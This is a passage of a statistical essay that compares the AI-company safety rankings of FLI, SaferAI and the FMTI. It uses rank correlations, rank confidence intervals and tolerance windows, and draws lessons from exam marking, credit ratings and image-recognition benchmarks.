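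We can also judge whether 0.6 is high by comparing it with the agreement among SaferAI's four dimensions. If we rank the five companies separately on each dimension, tau-b between pairs of these rankings averages 0.39, ranging from 0.12 (risk analysis with either treatment or governance) to 0.63 (identification with analysis). The three evaluators' overall rankings therefore agree with each other more than SaferAI's dimensions do on average, partly because an overall score averages out the peculiarities of its parts.

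### Spearman's rho

Tau treats every reversed pair alike, whether the two companies are neighbours or at opposite ends of the ranking. Rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, gives more weight to large moves. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on ranks in place of scores. Without ties it simplifies to

rho = 1 − 6 × Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the number of places between item i's positions in the two rankings. The formula adds up the squares of these moves and scales the total so that identical rankings get 1 and opposite ones get -1.

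Between FLI and SaferAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each move one place and Meta moves two. The squared differences in rank sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Between FLI and the FMTI, four companies move one place each, which gives a sum of 4 and a rho of 0.8. Between SaferAI and the FMTI, Google DeepMind moves two places and OpenAI and Meta move one each, so rho is again 0.7.

Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) note in *csranks*, a guide to statistical software for ranked data, that without ties rho is also the slope of a line fitted to one set of ranks against the other. A company that FLI ranks one place lower is, on average, 0.7 of a place lower in SaferAI's ranking. With ties, the shortcut formula is no longer exact, and tied items usually get the average of the places they occupy. Anthropic and OpenAI would both rank 1.5 on FLI's letter grades. The ordinary correlation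 of these ranks with SaferAI's is 0.79, so here too the coarser grades make the evaluators appear to agree more.

Rho weights distances in rank, a mild form of the assumption that ordinal methods are meant to avoid. Meta's two-place move counts four times as much as a one-place move, although Meta and Google DeepMind are only one percentage point apart in SaferAI's rating. Tau is easier to defend for that reason, and its value can be interpreted directly in terms of pairs.

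### Kendall's W for three or more evaluators

With three evaluators one could average the three values of rho. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, does something equivalent. First add up each company's ranks over all the evaluators:

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | FMTI | Sum of ranks | Difference from the mean of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
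| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | −2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 |

If the evaluators agree, the sums spread out, because the same company keeps coming first and the same one last. If they don't, high and low ranks cancel and the sums bunch around the mean. W compares the actual spread with the largest one possible:

W = 12 × S / (K² × (n³ − n))

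S is the sum of the squared differences in the last column, K is the number of evaluators, and n is the number of items. Here S = 36 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 25 = 74. Three identical rankings would give 90, so W is 74/90, or about 0.82.

W looks higher than the other coefficients partly because its scale is different. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. W = (1 + (K − 1) × r)/K, where r is the average rho over all pairs of evaluators. Here r is 0.73, which is a better figure than W to compare with the individual values of 0.7 and 0.8.

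### How little five companies can prove

Five items have 120 possible orders. Compared with any fixed ranking, one of these orders has no reversed pairs, four have one, and nine have two. If SaferAI's ranking were random, the chance of it having a tau of 0.6 or more with FLI's (at most two reversed pairs) would be 14/120, or about 12%. That is too high to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. To meet that standard, two evaluators could disagree on at most one pair, which happens by chance in 5 of the 120 orders (4%).

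The same tau would be much stronger evidence with more companies. Ten companies make 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.6 means the two evaluators order nine of those pairs differently. Only about 0.8% of the possible orders would produce nine or fewer disagreements.

Comparing all three evaluators at once also helps. With one ranking fixed, the other two can combine in 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways, and 217 of these give a W at least as high as the observed one. If the rankings were independent, agreement this strong would therefore occur only 1.5% of the time. But even if the evaluators agree more than they would by chance, a reader learns little from that about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is more careful.

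### Where the disagreement lies

FLI and SaferAI agree on first and second place and disagree only on the last three. SaferAI and the FMTI agree on first and last place but disagree on the three places in between. Tau is 0.6 in both cases, though the difference would matter to someone choosing among the leading developers or to a regulator looking for the weakest one.

Top-weighted measures take account of this. William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed *rank-biased overlap* (RBO) in 2010 for cases such as web search, where few people read beyond the first results. It looks at the first item in each ranking, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and notes each time what share the two lists have in common:

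RBO = (1 − p) × Σ_d p^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the fraction of the top d companies that the two lists share. The number p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights shrink as d increases. At p = 0.5, A(1) gets half of the total weight, A(2) a quarter and A(3) an eighth. The sum continues indefinitely, with A(d) equal to 1 once the top d on both lists includes every company.

The shares for FLI and SaferAI are 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. Reversing both rankings before the calculation gives the most weight to the bottom of the original rankings.

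| Evaluators | Pairs they reverse | tau | rho | RBO from the top | RBO from the bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI and SaferAI | Google DeepMind and Meta; Meta and xAI | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| FLI and FMTI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Meta and xAI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| SaferAI and FMTI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

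RBO is never negative. With five items and p = 0.5, two unrelated rankings score 0.39 on average, and two opposite rankings score 0.15. FLI and SaferAI therefore agree very well when RBO is weighted toward the top of the rankings, but no better than chance when it is weighted toward the bottom. Of the three pairs, they agree most on the top-weighted version and least on the bottom-weighted one. By rho, FLI and the FMTI agree most.

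The low values computed from the bottom of the rankings depend on FLI scoring xAI 0.07 points above Meta, which puts Meta last. The choice of p is also a judgment about what matters, and someone who chooses it after seeing the results can make the agreement look better or worse. With five companies, publishing the list of reversed pairs along with any coefficient is more informative.

### Easy comparisons

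Tau also depends on which companies are compared. All three evaluators rank Anthropic first, so leaving it out removes four agreements and no disagreements from each pair of evaluators. Tau among the other four companies is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 for all three pairs, so Anthropic accounts for about half of the agreement in the original figure.

Weak companies can have the same effect on a larger scale. SaferAI's three lowest scores went to Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%), none of which FLI rates. Suppose FLI added all three and also ranked them below Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The eight companies would form 28 pairs, and FLI and SaferAI would agree on all 15 that match a newcomer with one of the original five. If they also agreed on the order of the newcomers, tau would rise from 0.6 to 0.86. Even if they disagreed about every pair of newcomers, it would rise to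 0.64. In both cases, tau would rise without any change in how they rank the original five.

This is a real possibility in AI safety ratings because several developers have published no safety framework. Almost any evaluator of frameworks would rank them last, so including each one adds more easy agreements. The Future of Life Institute reports a similarly substantial gap between its top three companies and the other five in its winter edition.

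A high tau over a mixed group accurately describes that group, and it is useful to someone who wants to separate careful developers from careless ones. But it provides little information about how the evaluators would order the leaders. Calculating tau among the leaders alone addresses that question better, although three companies make only three pairs, and perfect agreement would then occur by chance one time in six.

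### Evaluators who share evidence

All the chance calculations above assume that the evaluators reach their rankings independently. FLI and SaferAI don't, since FLI builds its frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and, at least in the summer 2026 edition, its evidence. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a commitment in OpenAI's framework, FLI's reviewers could easily miss it too. Both would then mark OpenAI down, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the low rating.

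In the extreme case, one evaluator copies another. The rho between their rankings is then 1, whatever the companies are like. If the third ranking is unrelated to theirs, W averages 0.56, compared with 0.33 for three independent rankings. The chance that W is at least 0.82 rises from 1.5% to 17.5%, because only one real comparison is left.

FLI's ranking is far from a copy of SaferAI's. The frameworks domain makes up a sixth of FLI's overall score, and FLI's panel gave the three leaders the same letter there, so those letters cannot explain why FLI ranks Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI above Google DeepMind. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains keeps the three leaders in the same order and leaves xAI and Meta tied. This is only a rough check because letters are rounded, but it suggests that FLI and SaferAI would still agree about the top two if their ratings shared no material.

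All three evaluators also depend mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company overstated its precautions, all three evaluators could agree on a rank it doesn't deserve. Adding a fourth evaluator with the same sources wouldn't help much. An evaluator who could see a company's internal records or test its models directly would provide a much better check.

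An evaluator can also have ties to a company it rates. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the company that comes third in their ranking. G42 isn't one of the five companies here, so this doesn't affect the figures above, but a comparison that included it would need to account for the connection.

### How certain is a rank?

A rank correlation does not account for uncertainty in the evaluators' rankings. School and hospital league tables have the same problem. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued in 1996 that comparisons of these institutions must account for statistical uncertainty. A school's average depends on which pupils happened to sit the exam, and a small change in the averages can move a school in the middle of the table many places.

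Chetverikov and colleagues describe a way to put a confidence interval around a rank, which Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed. It works through differences between pairs:

1. Estimate each item's score and its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in that score.
2. For the item of interest, j, calculate a confidence interval for the difference between its score and every other item's. Make the intervals wide enough that all of them are right at once with 95% probability.
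3. Count the items that are clearly better than j, meaning that the whole interval is on their side of zero. Call this number B. Count the items that are clearly worse and call this number L.
4. The rank of j is then between B + 1 and n − L.

They apply it to the 2018 mathematics scores in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, for 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but the 95% interval for its rank runs from 7 to 23. Six countries were clearly better, fourteen were clearly worse, and the other sixteen couldn't be distinguished from the United Kingdom. The published top five were Japan, Korea, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland, but twelve countries could plausibly have belonged there. Switzerland came sixth, a third of a point behind Poland, and the standard error of that difference was nearly four points.

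The ends of the ranking were much more certain than the middle. Colombia was last with about 95% confidence even when the intervals had to be right for all countries at once, and Chile and Mexico each had only two possible ranks. Germany, in the middle, could have been anywhere from 7th to 24th.

PISA tests thousands of pupils in each country, whereas FLI's scores come from a panel of eight, and each domain needed grades from only three of them. Outsiders can treat the panel as a sample of the experts FLI might have asked, but they can't calculate a standard error without the individual grades. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's overall score had a standard error of 0.2 grade points, with independent errors. Two companies' scores would need to differ by more than about 0.77 points before one could be ranked above the other, with 95% confidence across all ten pairs. Anthropic,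 OpenAI and Google DeepMind could then each rank anywhere from 1st to 3rd, and xAI and Meta could each rank 4th or 5th. With a standard error of 0.1, Anthropic would be clearly ahead of Google DeepMind but still not of OpenAI.

Real errors wouldn't be independent, which would help FLI. A strict reviewer who grades every company lowers all their scores together, so the differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. The method accounts for this by subtracting twice the covariance of two scores (a measure of how far their errors move together) when it calculates the variance of their difference. FLI could therefore publish intervals for its ranks without revealing who gave which grade. It would need to be careful, because the general method relies on a large-sample approximation and a panel of eight is very small. Statisticians are still working on such cases, as in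 *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025).

The other two ratings involve no sample of experts or pupils, so their uncertainty comes mainly from the scorers' judgements and the choice of weights. The published results sometimes limit how much either could change the ranking. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic satisfied every FMTI indicator that OpenAI did, except for a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) and a policy on keeping and deleting data. Since Anthropic finished eleven points ahead, it must have satisfied thirteen indicators that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI would overtake it only if those two indicators together outweighed the thirteen.

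SaferAI's order is less secure because two of its gaps are only one percentage point. FLI's gap between xAI and Meta is just as narrow. If Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places in SaferAI's rating and nothing else changed, tau between FLI and SaferAI would fall to 0.4. If instead Google DeepMind moved ahead of Meta in SaferAI's rating and Meta moved ahead of xAI in FLI's, tau would rise to 1.

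## Agreement within a tolerance window

Rank correlation is unaffected by how strict each evaluator is. That suits a comparison between organisations, but reviewers on one panel, working from one rubric, should agree on the grades as well as the order. If one reviewer graded every company one step lower than a second reviewer did, their rankings would match and rho would be 1, yet they would never give a company the same grade. That one-step gap matters to anyone who averages their grades or compares them with a pass mark.

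Examiners, sports federations and others measure agreement by counting how often two evaluators' scores fall within a stated distance of each other, called a *tolerance window*.

### Exact agreement, adjacent agreement and kappa

Suppose two evaluators place item i at levels a_i and b_i of the same scale, numbered from the bottom. The two simplest measures are

exact agreement = share of items with a_i = b_i

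agreement within one level = share of items with |a_i − b_i| ≤ 1

Some publications use "adjacent agreement" for the second measure, and others use it only for scores exactly one level apart, so it's worth checking which definition applies to a reported figure.

As an example, suppose two reviewers give eight companies these grades, in the same order of companies:

- Reviewer 1: B, B, C, C, D, D, D, F
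- Reviewer 2: B, C, C, D, D, D, F, F

The two evaluators give the same letter to five of the eight companies, so exact agreement is 62.5%. Their letters for the other three companies are one apart, so agreement within one letter is 100%.

Some of this agreement would occur by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed *kappa*, which subtracts it:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed exact agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave as many Bs, Cs, Ds and Fs as they actually did, but assigned them at random. In the example, p_e is 17/64, or 27%, and kappa is 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

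Kappa treats a B against a C as no better than a B against F. Cohen's *weighted kappa*, from 1968, penalises larger differences more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ w_jk × o_jk) / (Σ w_jk × e_jk)

Here o_jk is the share of items that the first evaluator places at level j and the second at level k, e_jk is the share expected by chance, and w_jk is the penalty for that combination. The two usual penalties are the number of levels between the scores, |j − k|, and its square. In the example, the reviewers are 0.375 letters apart on average, compared with 1.125 by chance, so weighted kappa with the first penalty is 1 − 0.375/1.125 = 0.67. With the squared penalty, it is 0.82.

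The same sixteen grades therefore give 0.49, 0.67 or 0.82, so a published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless its weights are reported. Both penalties also assume that every step on the scale is the same size, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

### How chance flatters a window

A tolerance window makes agreement by chance much more likely. If two evaluators spread their scores evenly and at random over k levels, they agree exactly with probability 1/k and within one level with probability (3k − 2)/k². On a five-level scale, these probabilities are 20% and 52%. With the thirteen grades available to FLI's reviewers, from A+ to F, the probability that random scores fall within one grade of each other is about 22%.

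Real evaluators seldom spread their scores evenly, and bunched scores are more likely to fall within one level of each other by chance. Suppose two evaluators each use the middle of a five-level scale 50% of the time, the levels next to it 20% each, and the ends 5% each. If they assigned scores at random with these frequencies, their scores would be within one level of each other 77.5% of the time. If both used only Cs and Ds, they would always be within one letter of each other, even if they chose at random.

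Published figures for the MTEL, the Massachusetts teacher licensing tests, report identical and adjacent scores separately. On one written question, from a test that candidates took 1,272 times, the first two scorers gave identical scores in 67.4% of cases and adjacent scores in 31.3%, for a total of 98.7%. The inter-rater reliability was 0.80. On a question from another test, the total was almost the same (98.6%) and more of the scores were identical (75.2%), but reliability was only 0.75. A likely reason is that the second group's answers were more alike, which makes it easier for scorers to agree but harder for them to tell candidates apart.

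Essay scorers have long known that scores can agree by chance. *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* measured how much agreement, exact or within one point, could arise this way, using data from about 1,500 of the first candidates to take the writing test for American graduate schools. It recommends kappa and similar statistics over the simple agreement rates that many writing tests report.

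### Essay tests and the third reader

Windows can also be used to decide when a score needs another look. The GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, had two essays, each with two ratings, one of which could come from a computer program. Siegert and Guo report in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* that when an essay's two ratings differed by more than one point, a third rater, always a human, scored it to settle the difference. The final score was the average of four ratings, two for each essay.

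A one-point window is the narrowest that allows any difference, so the rule's strictness depends mainly on the length of the scale. Random scores would pass it 44% of the time on a six-level scale and 22% of the time on FLI's thirteen grades. The rule catches large errors, such as missing half an essay, but not a rater who is always one point too generous.

### Marking tolerances in England's examinations

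Exam boards in England set their windows in marks and adjust them by subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, reported in *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) that many boards allowed examiners to differ from a senior colleague by up to 6%, a maximum the boards had agreed among themselves. The tolerance was lower in many subjects and could be zero in mathematics. The justification is that two equally skilled examiners can give an essay different marks without either being wrong, which rarely happens with a calculation.

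Examiners are also less likely to agree exactly on questions worth more marks. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* found that, on questions worth up to ten marks, examiners agreed about as often as if they had judged each mark separately. This held for questions with one right answer and for those where examiners award a mark per valid point. Two examiners who agreed on 95% of single marks would therefore give identical totals on about 74% of six-mark questions and 60% of ten-mark questions. A fixed window of one mark would be more lenient for short questions than for long ones.

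The width also determines how different two exams appear. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, used the differences between examiners on individual questions to simulate whole scripts, and the results closely matched real scripts where they had them. Two of the papers, each worth 60 marks, came out like this:

| Distance from the senior examiners' mark | Share of simulated scripts, paper 36 | Share of simulated scripts, paper 6 |
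| --- | --- | --- |
| Same mark | 48.0% | 21.5% |
| Within 1 mark | 94.6% | 58.7% |
| Within 2 marks | 99.9% | 82.8% |
| Within 3 marks | 100% | 94.4% |
| Within 4 marks | 100% | 98.6% |

Six per cent of 60 marks is 3.6, so the widest tolerance would allow a difference of three whole marks. The two papers look almost equally well marked at that tolerance, but the difference between them is very large at a tolerance of one mark.

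Counting adjacent grades as agreement can also hide differences in how reliably examiners mark different subjects. In an update based on marking from summer 2017, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated how likely candidates were to receive the grade that senior examiners would have given them. The probability ranged from 0.52 for a qualification in English language and literature to 0.96 for one in mathematics. The probability of coming within one grade of the senior examiners' grade was above 0.95 for every qualification.

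Exam boards mostly use tolerances to check examiners while they work. Senior examiners choose some real answers, and Ofqual's *Marking and moderation* explains that they agree a mark and a tolerance for each. The boards then mix these "seeds" into the examiners' normal work without telling them which answers are seeds. In 2014 about one answer in twenty was a seed. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), an examiner who gives a seed a mark very different from the agreed one may now have to stop and retrain, and the board may check and correct the examiner's earlier marking.

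For scripts on paper, team leaders check samples instead. In 2014, the boards treated consistent strictness or generosity differently from erratic marking. If an examiner was within tolerance but consistently two marks too generous, the board deducted two marks from all of that examiner's scripts. If the marking was erratic, the board stopped the examiner from marking and had every script marked again. Examiners usually got no feedback on their first sample, because it might have changed how they marked the rest, and then no single correction would have fitted all their scripts.

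Tolerances work less well for deciding whose mark should stand. When a candidate challenges a result, a second examiner reviews the script. In 2014, over 80% of the resulting mark changes were within the original tolerance, so many may have replaced one reasonable mark with another. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) tested the idea of ignoring such small changes, using 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exams.

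In one of the exams, reviewers wanted to change the mark on about 80% of scripts. A two-mark tolerance reduced the share of marks changed to 26%, and a three-mark tolerance reduced it to 13%. Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging the marks of several examiners who had not seen the original mark. Reviewed marks were closest to that average with no tolerance and furthest from it with the three-mark tolerance. The tolerances added error because the small changes they discarded were often improvements.

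The most accurate method was to have two examiners mark the script independently and then resolve their differences. It brought 86% of marks within two marks of the true score, compared with 74% of the original marks. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the true score was an average that included the two examiners' own marks. Ofqual considered the advantage over an ordinary review noticeable but not substantial, given the cost. According to Tes, a challenge currently changes a grade only if the review finds a marking error and the corrected total falls in a different grade.

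### Credit ratings and gymnastics

Credit-rating agencies grade borrowers on long letter scales, and analysts measure disagreements between agencies in *notches*, the smallest steps on those scales. Moody's has 21 grades, from Aaa to C, so two ratings picked uniformly at random would fall within one notch of each other only about 14% of the time. The agencies use different letters, but investors match them using a standard table, in which Moody's Baa1 corresponds to S&P's BBB+.

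The agencies' own scales set the width of this window. When two ratings fall outside it, no third party resolves the difference. Both remain in force, and contracts or regulations specify which one counts. Even a one-notch difference can matter a great deal, because some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. At S&P, BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating and BB+ is the next rating down. If one agency rates a bond at BBB- and another rates it at the equivalent of BB+, they agree within one notch, but an investor may have to treat their ratings very differently.

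Hugues Mercier and Sandro Heiniger, who helped the International Gymnastics Federation design its system for monitoring judges, found that judges differ less on excellent routines than on poor ones, which have more faults to notice and deduct. They therefore measure a judge's error relative to the usual error for that apparatus and quality of performance, so a deviation that would be normal for a routine full of mistakes can be an outlier for a nearly perfect one. The federation can use the results to give judges feedback, choose judges for major competitions and look for national bias.

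AI safety graders may have a similar problem in a different part of the scale. In winter 2025, FLI gave every company a D or an F for existential safety. If individual reviewers had also used only the four lowest grades (D+, D, D- and F), two reviewers choosing at random would have been within one grade of each other 62.5% of the time. If a panel seems to agree best in that domain, the reason might just be that its reviewers used a narrower range of grades.

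### Why a window needs a common scale

All these windows depend on a shared scale. Examiners use the same mark scheme and test themselves against the same seeds. Credit ratings can be compared with decades of defaults, which helps keep BBB+ and Baa1 close in meaning. Even experienced raters need such checks. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* describes how raters can drift from a rubric over time and how test-makers use sets of calibration essays to control that drift.

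Among the AI safety evaluators, FLI's reviewers come closest to meeting this condition. They read the same evidence and grade against the same descriptions, so it makes sense to measure how often two of them come within one grade of each other. FLI could publish exact agreement, agreement within one grade and weighted kappa for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. It requires at least three grades for each company in each domain, so eight companies and six domains would give at least 144 pairs of grades. It could also ask another reviewer to assess any company on which two reviewers differed by, say, more than three grades.

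Seeding would be harder than it is with exam scripts, which are anonymous, because a reviewer who reads about a company's whistleblower policy and latest model will usually recognise the company. FLI also lets its reviewers decide how important each indicator is, so some of their disagreement is legitimate, as it is among examiners marking essays. A reasonable window would have to allow for that disagreement, and its width could only be set using data from the panel.

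FLI, SaferAI and the FMTI have no common scale, so a tolerance window applied to their published scores mostly measures how strictly each one grades. Suppose we divide each scale into five equal bands, with an A as the top of FLI's scale. Anthropic's 2.67 grade points from FLI put it in the second band from the top, while its 34% from SaferAI puts it in the second band from the bottom. FLI and SaferAI would then appear to disagree about Anthropic, even though both rank it first.

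A conversion table, like the one investors use for credit ratings, would not help where evaluators rank companies differently. For safety frameworks, FLI's panel put Google DeepMind three grades above Meta (C+ and D+), while SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. No table that preserves SaferAI's order can bring both companies within one grade of FLI's result, because it would have to convert 20% to at least a C and 21% to at most a C-.

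Two ratings can also agree often within a tolerance window and still rank items differently. Badr and colleagues compared two hospital ratings that were within one level of each other for three quarters of hospitals but had a low rank correlation.

### Comparing ranks with a window

Ranks are a scale that any set of evaluators can share, provided they all rank the same companies. One can then count how many companies two evaluators place within one rank of each other:

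| Evaluators | Same rank | Within one rank | Companies further apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI and SaferAI | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Meta |
| FLI and FMTI | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |
| SaferAI and FMTI | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Google DeepMind |

Of the three pairs of evaluators, FLI and the FMTI agree most when ranks may differ by one place and least when ranks must match exactly. They give only Anthropic the same rank, but their ranks for each of the other four companies differ by one place. Kendall's tau is 0.6 for all three pairs, so the apparent differences in agreement come from the choice of window.

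With five companies, luck explains a good deal of this. Two unrelated rankings would place 2.6 of the five within one rank on average, which is 52%, the same as for random scores on five levels. They would place at least four within one rank 20% of the time (24 of the 120 possible orders) and all five about 7% of the time (8 of 120).

A window of one rank also doesn't reflect how far apart the companies' scores are. In FLI's full list of eight, Google DeepMind is third with 2.08 points and xAI is fourth with 1.17. An evaluator who swapped them would be within one rank on both, despite reversing a difference of 0.91 points, about three grades. Alibaba Cloud is eighth with 0.98 points, four places below xAI but only 0.19 points behind. An evaluator who swapped those two would seem to disagree badly with FLI, even though FLI's panel scored them almost the same.

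### Reporting near-equal scores as ties

A tolerance window works better when applied to one evaluator's scores before ranking them. FLI's bottom five companies in winter 2025 were xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98). Their scores span 0.19 points, less than the 0.3 or 0.4 that usually separates neighbouring grades on FLI's scale. Listing all five as tied for fourth place would be more accurate than ranking them fourth to eighth. Meta and xAI changed places in the next edition.

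Averaging many grades can make a difference smaller than one grade meaningful, but only if the individual grades vary little enough. Each company's score averages at least 18 grades, three for each of the six domains. If individual grades have a standard deviation of s around the panel's average and their errors are independent, the difference between two companies' scores has a 95% margin of error of about 0.65 × s with 18 grades each. The 0.19-point difference between xAI and Alibaba Cloud would exceed that margin only if s were below 0.29, or about one grade. With eight reviewers grading every domain, s would have to be below about 0.48.

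Experts who choose their own weights could easily differ by more than that. The true margin could still be smaller, because a reviewer's general strictness doesn't affect the differences between companies. Until FLI calculates the margin from the individual grades, one grade is a reasonable but rough window.

FLI's letter grades can separate companies with nearly equal scores and tie companies that are further apart. DeepSeek has a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-, although their scores differ by only 0.04 points. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade with a difference of 0.36 points, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different grades with a difference of only 0.23. A tolerance window avoids this because it uses the distance between scores instead of fixed bands.

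However, the same window has to apply to the whole list. A width of 0.3 points also ties OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so FLI's order becomes Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second, and the other five tied for fourth. Among the five companies that all three evaluators rated, FLI and the FMTI then no longer disagree about any pair, because both of their disagreements were about companies that FLI scored nearly equally. FLI and SaferAI still disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, and this disagreement deserves more attention because FLI's scores for the two are almost a full point apart.

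With a slightly wider window of 0.4 points, Anthropic ties with OpenAI and OpenAI ties with Google DeepMind, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind are 0.59 points apart and don't tie. The three therefore can't share a place. One solution is to group companies only when the group's highest and lowest scores differ by no more than the window, as is the case for FLI's bottom five. Another is to publish a list of the tied pairs without grouping them.

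Companies that tie on the overall score can still be very different. FLI gave xAI a C for information sharing and an F for current harms, while Meta got a D- and a D+, respectively. A customer worried about harmful output would not consider them equal. The scores should also be shown next to the tied ranks, since Ofqual's experiment suggests that differences too small to justify a firm order still contain some information.

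## Whether AI safety rankings are stable when scores are not

The case for ordinal methods assumes that a company's score depends heavily on who rates it and how, but its rank doesn't. This could be wrong in several ways. Two evaluators could rank the same companies differently. One evaluator could change its ranking in the next edition, even if the companies had hardly changed. The ranking could also depend on a scoring rule that few readers notice, such as how to count a test on which a model cheated.

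### Image recognition, where the order held

The best evidence for stable rankings in AI comes from image recognition. For years researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Because everyone used the same test images, some suspected that the models had become good at those images in particular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

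In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but very different in other respects, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, although their accuracy was different.

These results are strong and fit the hypothesis exactly, but every model in these studies had the same task, labeling pictures. The researchers changed the pictures without changing what counted as a right answer, whereas safety evaluators often disagree about what counts as one.

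### The same companies, another evaluator

SaferAI rated Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch rated it fifteen points below. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower scope of their assessment, and their scores on individual criteria show where Meta benefited. Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on risk modelling (41%) because its framework describes concrete scenarios for each catastrophe it considers, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Google DeepMind's framework covers more of the suggested risk areas than any other, but its only statement about some provisions is that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

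Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement each other instead of conflicting. That's reasonable, but it doesn't support the hypothesis that rankings are stable. If Meta is ahead on written commitments and Google DeepMind is ahead on safety practices overall, a reader first has to decide which of the two to rank companies by.

Stability should be easier to find where the evaluators share a set of indicators, as FLI and SaferAI do for safety frameworks. FLI's winter 2025 grades had a tau-b of only 0.52 with SaferAI's ranking, partly because three companies tied at C+. In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reports five different grades for the five companies:

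| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | FLI frameworks grade, winter 2025 | FLI frameworks grade, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The summer grades agree with SaferAI's ranking on nine of the ten pairs of companies, which gives a tau of 0.8. Tau rose from the winter edition mostly because FLI's reviewers no longer tied any companies. In winter, they had already agreed with SaferAI on five of the six pairs they separated. The two rankings disagree on Google DeepMind and Meta in both editions, but FLI's gap between them shrank from three grades to one.

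This is the best evidence that a ranking of AI companies can stay the same when the evaluator changes, but it has two weaknesses. The two evaluators shared evidence as well as indicators for the summer edition. The SaferAI percentages are also older than the summer grades, and at least one company, Anthropic, had replaced its framework in the meantime. A fairer test would compare the summer grades with the ratings SaferAI updated in July 2026.

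### The same evaluator, the next edition

FLI rated eight companies in both of its last two editions. (Mistral joined in summer 2026 and came ninth.) The table shows their overall scores in grade points, with ranks among the eight in brackets.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | −0.03 |
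| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (7) | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (5) | 0.88 (5) | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 (6) | 1.32 (4) | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (7) | 0.47 (8) | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (8) | 0.87 (6) | −0.11 |

Five of the 28 pairs of companies changed order, which makes tau 0.64. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their order and stayed ahead of the other five companies, so none of the 18 pairs that include one of them changed. Five of the ten pairs among the other companies did change, so tau for that group is zero, the same as random shuffling would give on average.

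As measured by correlation, the scores were more stable than the ranking, contrary to the hypothesis that ranks stay the same when scores change. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.96, whereas Spearman's rho, which uses only the ranks, is 0.79. The top three companies kept their ranks, but their scores also changed by no more than 0.07 points. Most of the companies whose scores changed a lot also changed rank.

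The comparison is slightly biased against the ranking, because much of the 0.96 comes from the large gap between the top three and the rest, which appears in both editions. But that gap is real information that ranks discard.

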